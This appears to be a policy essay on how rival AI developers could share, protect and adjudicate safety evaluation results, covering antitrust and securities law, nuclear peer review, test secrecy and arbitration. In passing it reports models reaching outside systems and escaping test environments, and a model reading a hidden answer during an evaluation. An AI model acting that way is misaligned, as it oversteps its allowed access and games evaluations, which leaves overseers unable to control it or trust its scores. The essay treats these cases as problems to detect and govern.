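A rival learns almost nothing from a hash, but developers can't compare their models using hashes alone. A shared metric requires at least four kinds of information, each of which can hurt the company that discloses it.

| Information | Why the other parties need it | What disclosure could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, including those of unreleased models | To see who has reached a threshold | Rivals learn how far ahead or behind the developer is |
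| Test questions and scoring rules | To repeat the test | Developers can train on the questions, and questions about weapons or hacking can help attackers |
| Training facts, such as compute, data and methods | To interpret a loss or explain a sudden jump | Rivals copy what worked, and the whole field speeds up |
| Incidents and near misses | To look for the same fault at home | Attackers learn of unrepaired weaknesses, and regulators and plaintiffs gain evidence |

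Developers probably lose the least by sharing scores. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he accepted that competitors would see more clearly where the company stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted by thezvi). A developer could also disclose only whether a model has passed a threshold. If the threshold is 150 on an index, rivals would learn that the model had passed it, but not whether it scored 151 or 170.

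Details of how a model was trained are the most valuable information to a rival, but developers seldom need to share them to apply a safety threshold to finished models. When a company reports an accident, it bears all of the legal risk, while other companies get most of the benefit because the reporting company has already learned the lesson.

### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and bare agreements to cut output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says a pacing agreement could fall into the first group because it resembles a promise among competitors to produce less. The law firm thinks a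 court would take a very different view of companies that invested jointly in safety research but each set its own development timeline.

Sharing safety findings is much easier to defend under antitrust law than sharing competitive information. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this with sharing model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences, and treats discussions of capabilities, release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as legally riskier. Sharing a released model's score on an agreed metric is fairly harmless, but developers that have agreed to a limit based on that metric most need the scores of each other's next models, which may reveal a competitor's plans.

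A safety motive may not help much in defending an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would come close to that argument if they defended a limit on competition by saying that racing produces unsafe models. They would have a better case if the limit were a necessary part of a joint testing programme.

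EU law is no more lenient. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements, expressly including those that limit technical development. It allows an exception if an agreement improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The European Commission's guidelines treat exchanging future plans as especially risky and exchanging old, public or pooled data as much safer.

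In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. The carmakers held back an improvement that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back the source of the danger. A regulator might well care about this difference, but Article 101 doesn't mention it, and an American exemption wouldn't bind the Commission.

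### The exemption the developers reportedly sought

No public record shows that the developers had obtained an exemption for a coordinated slowdown by early December 2026. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. These statements are compatible, since the talks appear to have concerned cooperation on safety, while Amodei also wanted limits on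 progress.

A narrower bill in Congress, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable, the senators' text had reportedly gone into the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill at the end of November, judging by *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As described, the exemption would cover many incident reports but not an agreement about pace.

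An older exemption, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that exchange cyber threat indicators and defences, but its authorities expire on 11 December 2026. The House version of the same defence bill would extend them through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that a new exemption is necessary. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for large companies to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a specific concern.

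Private lawyers disagree mainly about how much certainty companies need. Evan Miller of Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Holland & Knight considers existing protection partial and sees a role for new legislation. Most antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

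The FTC and the Justice Department currently have no general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their guidelines in 2024 and didn't ask for comments on new ones until February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). Developers could instead ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. But Mondaq points out that agency guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

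Smaller competitors have their own reason to object. The newsletter aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. The newsletter exaggerates how far this has gone, because the leading developers have no common thresholds yet. But a standards body run by the three largest developers would have a real conflict of interest.

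The parties could avoid much of the problem if a government set the limit and each developer reported to the government separately, because a legal duty isn't an agreement between competitors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to a federal bill.

### What Anthropic could publish after its share offering

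In late November, thezvi suggested that securities law might prevent Anthropic from answering OpenAI with loss figures of its own. He said Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December and mentioned Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over material errors or omissions in the registration statement for a share offering. If Anthropic published an important number that was missing from its registration statement, investors might ask why it had been left out.

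Anthropic announced its share price on 18 November and trading began the next day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so 14 December is the right date for the end of the 25 days. But the 25 days come from the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 174, which covers dealers' duty to give buyers a prospectus. The rule doesn't forbid the company from publishing facts about its business, and federal securities law doesn't define "quiet period".

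The strictest phase of the IPO quiet period comes before the public filing, according to Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June under a rule that permits only a short notice with limited details. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the company filed publicly on 26 October.

The concern about Section 11 is better founded. A company has few defences if its registration statement omitted material information that it was required to include. The test applies to the statement as it stood when it took effect, so a later publication can't create an omission, but plaintiffs could use the publication as evidence of one.

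Anthropic's conduct suggests that these rules made it cautious about publishing but did not stop it. Kaplan published the loss curves on 4 December, ten days before the period ended. Anthropic had also let METR publish its assessment on 5 November, between the public filing and the sale. McCandlish's explanation of the redactions that day, which ETV Bharat reproduced, does not mention securities law.

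The offering also made public information that Anthropic might otherwise have kept private. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that the filing disclosed a training pause of more than a month and described four models that reached outside computer systems during tests. But companies word promises to investors carefully. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would act alone in accepting embedded evaluators but wanted the rest of its pacing plan to cover the whole industry.

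Anthropic faces a more lasting restriction now that its shares trade publicly. According to its prospectus, it planned to sell shares to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so some companies that might receive its data also had a stake in its share price. Under Regulation FD, a company that gives material information to shareholders who may trade on it must generally make that information public, unless the shareholders agree to keep it confidential. An unreleased model's score could easily be material. A data-sharing agreement would therefore need confidentiality terms and limits on trading, or Anthropic could send the scores to an outside body that holds no shares.

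### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The industry already has one formal channel for sharing safety data. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats such as attempted misuse, and capabilities that raise safety or security concerns. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

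Little is public about the Forum's results. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions that three of the members, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were working together by April 2026 against Chinese groups that copied their models. This shows that rivals can cooperate against a common threat, but it is weak evidence that they would tell one another about their own failures or about a model that had crossed a dangerous threshold. Nothing public suggests that the Forum's members regularly exchange comparable scores for unreleased models.

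### Peer review among nuclear operators

Nuclear operators share more safety data, and they began doing so after a lesson from one plant failed to reach another. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered, but the staff at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania didn't learn of the mistake. When a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979, the operators made the same mistake and part of the core melted.

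American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

Both organisations collect performance indicators with common definitions, including workers' radiation exposure and the reliability of safety systems. One counts unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year:

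rate = automatic shutdowns × 7,000 / operating hours.

A reactor with two automatic shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 1.75 per 7,000 hours. Because the indicator excludes manual shutdowns, an operator can improve the figure by shutting the reactor down manually just before the automatic system does. Including them, however, might make operators hesitate when they ought to act. An AI agreement that penalised developers for each reported incident would similarly give them a reason not to look for incidents.

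INPO also sends teams to each plant about every two years. INPO staff and engineers from other companies watch the work, interview employees and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The grades are not public. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO disclosed them at a meeting of chief executives, who could then put pressure on the companies with the worst grades.

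Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires INPO membership and takes INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums, which gives utilities a financial reason to earn good ratings. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because it thought companies would share less if information they had volunteered became public.

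The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed to the decline, but the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities earn more when reactors keep running. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

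Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, but the big changes came after the regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's reviewers nor federal inspectors had found the damage, and the plant's indicators had looked good.

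WANO has less power because its members answer to many regulators and insurers. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its members agreed to have every plant reviewed at least once every four years.

An accident at one AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them, as with nuclear operators. But American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility lost little by teaching another to run its plants better, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. An insurer could put similar pressure on developers only if they needed its coverage to operate.

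### Keeping a common test secret

Developers could also share a hidden set of questions, but they would have to trust whoever wrote and kept it. If each developer wrote some of the questions, each would know part of the test in advance. It would be better to have outside experts, paid from a common fund, write the questions, and a custodian that neither trains models nor owns shares in a developer keep them. OpenAI's code is an example of the weakness of leaving a test with one competitor, even though the company let Microsoft use it.

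The custodian could work in this way:

1. Two groups of experts write and check the questions without showing them to any developer.
2. The custodian sorts them into sets of equal difficulty, publishes a hash of each set and stores the questions offline.
3. Each developer files the hash of its model before the custodian opens a set.
4. All developers take the same set within a short period.
5. The custodian retires the set, checks for leaks and later publishes the questions so that outsiders can look for errors.

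The short period matters because a developer usually runs the model being tested on its own servers, where its staff could read the questions. ARC Prize calls some of its test tasks "semi-private" for this reason. Secure hardware could keep simple questions hidden from them. Without it, a custodian who used 100 questions each quarter would need 400 new ones every year.

The custodian can put a unique random string in the test files to detect accidental leaks. A model that can complete the string has probably seen the files in training. A developer trying to cheat would delete the string, so the custodian should also compare the model's scores on an old test set and a new one.

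Suppose a model answers 70 percent of 200 old questions correctly but only 60 percent of 200 new ones. If the sets are equally hard and the questions are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of the old set about 2 percent of the time. With 50 questions in each set, it would do so about one time in seven. The custodian can check that the sets are equally hard by running older models whose training ended before the questions were written.

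A perplexity test could need less secrecy, because the custodian could use text that people wrote after the developer filed its model's hash. That text can't have been in the model's training data. Every model would need a score on the same text, including a few old reference models so that scores from different periods could be compared. The custodian would also have to exclude text written by AI, because a model may predict its own style unusually well.

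### Comparing figures without publishing them

The simplest arrangement is to use a trusted third party as custodian. Each developer sends its exact scores to the custodian, which announces only which models are past the threshold. Rivals learn very little, but the custodian's staff, and anyone who breaks into its computers, could see all the exact scores.

Pooled summaries are a better way to share data about incidents. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reports that Lehane compared AI safety cooperation with aviation. US airlines send flight data to a programme run with the nonprofit MITRE, which combines the records so that an airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing a named rival's data.

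When a group has only a few members, its average can reveal a single member's result. If five developers' average score rises from 150 to 152 after only one of them submits a new model, everyone can work out that its score rose by 10. For many years, American antitrust agencies had a safety zone for surveys of prices and costs, written for health care. It required a third party, data more than three months old and at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of a figure. The agencies withdrew it in 2023. Even if they restored something similar for AI, data more than three months old would often come too late to be useful for a threshold.

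Developers can also calculate a joint result without giving anyone the individual numbers. Suppose three companies have research accelerations of 1.4, 1.9 and 2.3 and want the average:

1. Each company splits its number into three random parts that add up to it. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.
2. Each company adds the three parts it now holds and publishes the total.
3. The three totals add up to 5.6, which gives an average of about 1.87.

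None of the three companies has seen another's number, but two of them could work out the third's by combining what they know. With more elaborate methods, the companies could learn how many of their numbers are above 2 and nothing else. In 2008, Danish farmers used this type of computation to trade sugar beet contracts without showing their bids to the buyer or to one another. It works well for simple sums, but running a whole frontier model on encrypted data would be far too slow.

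| Method | What rivals learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Only what the agreement lets it announce | One organisation holds everyone's secrets |
| Pooled summaries | Averages, and sometimes one member's change | Can't show which developer crossed a threshold |
| Encrypted computation | The agreed result, and whatever they can infer by comparing it with their own figures | A developer can enter a false number |

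Encryption does not stop a developer from lying about its score, so an evaluator would still have to sign every number. If the parties trust that evaluator with the scores, they gain little from encryption. Encryption is more useful when each company has its own evaluator and the evaluators may not show each other their figures.

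## Settling a disputed evaluation

An evaluator's signature shows where a figure came from, but two evaluators can sign different figures for the same model. Suppose an agreement requires a delay if a model breaks into at least 50 of 100 practice networks. The developer's own team finds that the model breaks into 44, while an outside auditor, using 100 similar networks, finds that it breaks into 53. The parties' next step should depend on why the results differ.

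| Disagreement about | In this case | Way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The auditor suspects that the developer tested a weaker version of the model | Check the records and repeat the test |
| Method | The auditor gave the model two attempts at each network, and the developer gave it one | A ruling on what the specification requires |
| Interpretation | Both accept the results but disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold | A panel of experts |
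| Acceptable risk | Both think the model has probably crossed, but one thinks a delay would do more harm than the model | A political decision |

Each party can write down what result would change its mind, to find out which kind of dispute they have. If both name a score, a repeat test may be enough. If one can't name a result, the dispute is probably about acceptable risk, and more testing would only postpone the decision. METR and Anthropic had seen much the same figures for July but disagreed about what an estimate just under the threshold meant, so running the benchmarks again would have helped very little.

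### Repeating the test

A repeat test could go like this:

1. The parties confirm the model's hash and agree on every setting before anyone starts.
2. Both testers run an older reference model with a well-known score. If their results differ, they find the cause first.
3. Both test the disputed model on the same new tasks, with the other side's staff watching.
4. They exchange logs and mark each other's runs.
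5. They pool the valid results, and the pooled score counts.

The parties have to accept the last step in advance, because a repeat test often doesn't settle a close result. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap of nine networks or more between the two results about one time in five. Pooling the results gives 97 successes out of 200, or 48.5 percent, with a 95 percent margin of about 7 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 1.5 points would require about 4,300 networks.

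The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that has since changed its name, has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a proof of concept. The institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts that were missing from a text it had to use. Small differences in method and the techniques that companies use to run a model more cheaply could both affect the results. Two institutes could therefore get different scores for the same model if they rented it from different hosts.

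In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in ten languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They gave two open models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. AI judges and human reviewers sometimes marked the same answer differently, and how often they did so varied with the language. Because they were marking the same answer, running the model again wouldn't remove these differences.

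In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and paid less attention to the models' scores.

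The exercises are an encouraging sign for technical cooperation, but no institute stood to lose anything from a high or low score. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants in the third exercise, although most frontier developers are American.

### Ruling on the method

If two testers got different results because they followed different rules, repeating the tests will probably produce the same results. Someone has to decide which rule the agreement requires. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, whether the model was past a 24-hour threshold would have depended on a ruling about how to count cheating.

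Such a ruling needs no new test:

1. The parties put the question in one sentence, without the scores: "Does an attempt count as a failure if the model read the hidden answer?"
2. Each side explains how it reads the specification and cites earlier rulings.
3. A small committee decides and publishes its reasons.
4. The evaluator recalculates the score from the existing logs.
5. The ruling applies to everyone until the parties amend the specification.

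Leaving out the scores makes it harder for the committee to choose the answer it wants. Its members may still guess who would benefit, since a developer near a limit will usually argue for the lower score.

Financial markets have used committees of this kind since 2009. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, and a committee of ten dealers and five other investors decides whether an event meets the contract's definition. A decision needs 12 of the 15 votes. If the committee falls short, outside reviewers decide. On 1 March 2012 the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece's debt restructuring did not yet qualify. Eight days later, after Greece had used legal clauses to force unwilling bondholders to take part, the committee ruled unanimously that it qualified.

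Critics object that committee members may own the swaps they rule on. The 12-vote requirement gives some protection when members have opposite interests, as buyers and sellers of swaps do. It would give less protection on a committee of AI developers, who might all prefer a lenient reading because each expects to need one later.

### When experts read the same evidence differently

An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design together to find out where they disagree and what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, organised one on AI risk in 2023 and published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Of the 22 participants, the "concerned" were AI specialists and the "skeptics" were mostly superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

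For eight weeks the two groups read, debated and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views about a catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the debate.

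One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The answer would also depend on an evaluation, which the two groups could dispute.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group gave a median 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe decline in human numbers or wellbeing within 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave a median of 30 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

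The institute found similar results in 2025, when it checked the early forecasts from a larger tournament it had held in 2022. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to participants' views on extinction, so a panel can't simply follow whoever has forecast better so far.

People who disagree about forecasts may still agree on what to measure. The same year, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* and the two computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* published a list of points they shared. Although they still expected very different futures, they agreed that alignment was unsolved, that audits and transparency would help, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

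Outside AI, a large collaboration published a test of two rival theories of consciousness in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of both theories registered their predictions before other laboratories tested 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of each theory. Agreeing on the predictions beforehand had at least made them visible as failures, but the supporters disagreed about how much the failures mattered.

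The dispute over Anthropic's research speed is narrower and may be easier to test. Suppose one side thinks capability jumped once and will now grow at its old rate of about 15 index points a year, while the other expects the recent rate of 29 points a year to continue. Over six months, they predict gains of 7.5 and 14.5 points. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, the measured gain has a standard error of 2.8, so six months of data would usually favour one side. But a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the past data, and it would produce a gain of about 12 points, which is too close to 14.5 to tell the two apart.

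### Arbitration and final offers

If the parties can't wait for more data, they can ask a panel for a binding figure. In ordinary arbitration the panel may choose any figure, so a party that expects a compromise gains by exaggerating. In final-offer arbitration each side submits one figure, and the panel must choose one of them. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since 1974, and most players and clubs reach a deal before the hearing.

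Suppose an agreement lengthens a developer's waiting period as its research acceleration rises. The developer wants a low figure for acceleration, and the challenger submits 2.2. The panel picks whichever offer is closer to its own estimate, which both sides expect to follow a bell curve centred on 1.95 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Developer's offer | Result if the panel splits the difference | Chance of winning under final offer | Average result under final offer |
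|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.70 | 11% | 2.09 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 31% | 1.98 |
| 1.7 | 1.95 | 50% | 1.95 |
| 1.9 | 2.05 | 69% | 1.99 |

With a panel that splits the difference, the developer does best with the most extreme claim it can get away with. Under final offer an extreme claim usually loses, and 1.7 gives the lowest average. The challenger faces the same calculation from the other side. If both care only about the average result, neither can do better by moving once the gap between their offers is

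gap = σ × √(2π), or about 2.5 × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the panel's estimate as the parties see it. Here the gap is 0.5, from 1.7 to 2.2. Better evidence makes the panel more predictable and brings the offers closer together, while on a question where nobody can guess the panel's view, both sides can still make fairly extreme claims.

In final-offer arbitration, a panel that believes the true figure is 1.95 must still choose 1.7 or 2.2 if those are the parties' offers. The method also adds little when a duty depends on a single threshold. If the duty begins at 2, the developer can offer 1.99 and the challenger 2.00, and the panel will decide only whether it thinks the true value is below 2. Final-offer arbitration suits duties that grow with the number, such as a waiting period or a penalty.

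### Choosing the panel, and what applies in the meantime

In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member, and those two choose a chair. The members named by the two sides tend to support whoever chose them, so in effect the chair decides. In 2010, the Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg reviewed about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and states. He found 34 dissenting opinions, and nearly all of them favoured the party that had appointed the dissenter.

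It would be better for the parties to approve a standing list of 20 experts before any dispute arises and draw three at random for each case, leaving out anyone with recent ties to the developer or its rivals. Finding 20 may be hard because few people can test frontier models. The European Commission's AI Office has been working on who would qualify. It published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and sought experts' views on embedded evaluations in its *Call for participants*.

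An agreement also needs a way to fill vacancies on the panel that settles disputes if a party refuses to cooperate. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which since December 2019 has had too few members to hear new cases. A country that loses a trade dispute can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting an outside authority, such as the head of an established arbitration court, make any overdue appointment, and by keeping the first ruling in force during an appeal.

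What a developer may do while a case is pending matters because models improve quickly. At 29 index points a year, a developer gains about 2.4 points during a 30-day case and 14.5 during a six-month one. A developer that may carry on as usual has a reason to drag out the case, but if it must stop, a rival can hold it back with a weak complaint. The agreement could instead let the developer keep the disputed model in its existing uses, under closer monitoring, but not release it more widely or use it to build a successor. The international tribunal in the tuna case likewise restricted experimental fishing before anyone had decided who was right. A 30-day deadline, with costs for a party that misses it, would limit the damage from a wrong complaint.

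### Who can decide now

Nobody can yet settle such a dispute for all developers.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A company's board | Delay the company's own model | Rivals have little reason to trust it |
| The planned industry standards body | Could rule on methods for its members | It had not started work at the last report |
| The US task force | Discuss the White House Accord with the signatories | The Accord has no legal force |
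| The European Commission | Evaluate a model and restrict it in the EU | It has no agreed capability threshold to apply |

A company's board can act fastest when an evaluation is disputed. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power may settle a dispute between a company's staff and its auditor, but the directors would be judging a product that the company's income depends on.

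President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the task force in October. The task force is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). When it met the Accord's signatories on 3 December, officials and companies restated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies endorsed this official interpretation of a technical risk, so the meeting does not show what the task force would do if a company objected.

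The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains. Under the EU's AI Act, a case could proceed as follows:

1. The Commission's AI Office asks the developer for documents.
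2. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a suspected risk at EU level.
3. If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
4. The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
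5. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission has publicly used only the first of these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday. Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. These requests are useful in disputes about data because a developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

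On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the Commission could open investigations. By early December no evaluation of a model had been announced.

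An evaluation by the Commission might not settle a dispute about a pacing agreement. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't specify a capability score at which they have to stop. The Commission could find that a developer had tested its model badly without deciding whether the model had crossed a limit the developers had agreed on. It could still help by sharing its findings with the agreement's panel, as far as confidentiality allows.

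### What the United States and China have discussed

A limit that binds only American companies would leave out their Chinese rivals. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

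The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one result that Bessent named afterwards, an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, without describing them, but this claim needs better confirmation.

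The governments have talked about how to test models, but there is no public sign that they have discussed a common metric or threshold. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Exchanging test methods is compatible with that position, since it obliges nobody to stop. It could still help, because two countries that run the same test will at least know which results they disagree about.

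### Experts and the public

Experts should decide whether a test followed its specification. The number of networks a model broke into is a question of fact, which a parliament can't settle by voting. A government might also avoid finding out the answer if it is under pressure from a domestic developer it favors.

The case for experts is weaker when the dispute is about acceptable risk. In the 2023 study, the concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. At 20 percent, a precaution that would prevent the catastrophe entirely is worth taking if the catastrophe is more than five times as bad as the precaution's drawbacks, but at 0.12 percent the catastrophe would have to be over 800 times as bad. Whoever appoints the panel could therefore settle the outcome by choosing its members from one group. Expertise also cannot show how much risk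 millions of people should bear for faster medical research or a lead over China.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have already answered it with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Repeating a test would not change their minds about how much risk to accept, but a court enforcing their law would need experts to decide which models count as superintelligent.

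AI regulators could copy how Britain divides responsibility for monetary policy. The government sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates and publishes its members' votes. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. Elected politicians could similarly set the threshold for AI models and say how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. A panel would then decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and publish its vote and reasons.

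The division would never be exact, because experts make value judgements when they choose a scale or decide how cautious to be about missing data. Commercial secrets make these judgements even harder for voters to check. A few legislators with access to the unredacted evidence could question the panel in private and report whether its public reasons were complete. These legislators should be able to change the threshold for future models, but not to overturn the panel's finding on the current one, because developers that lost a case would then appeal to them.
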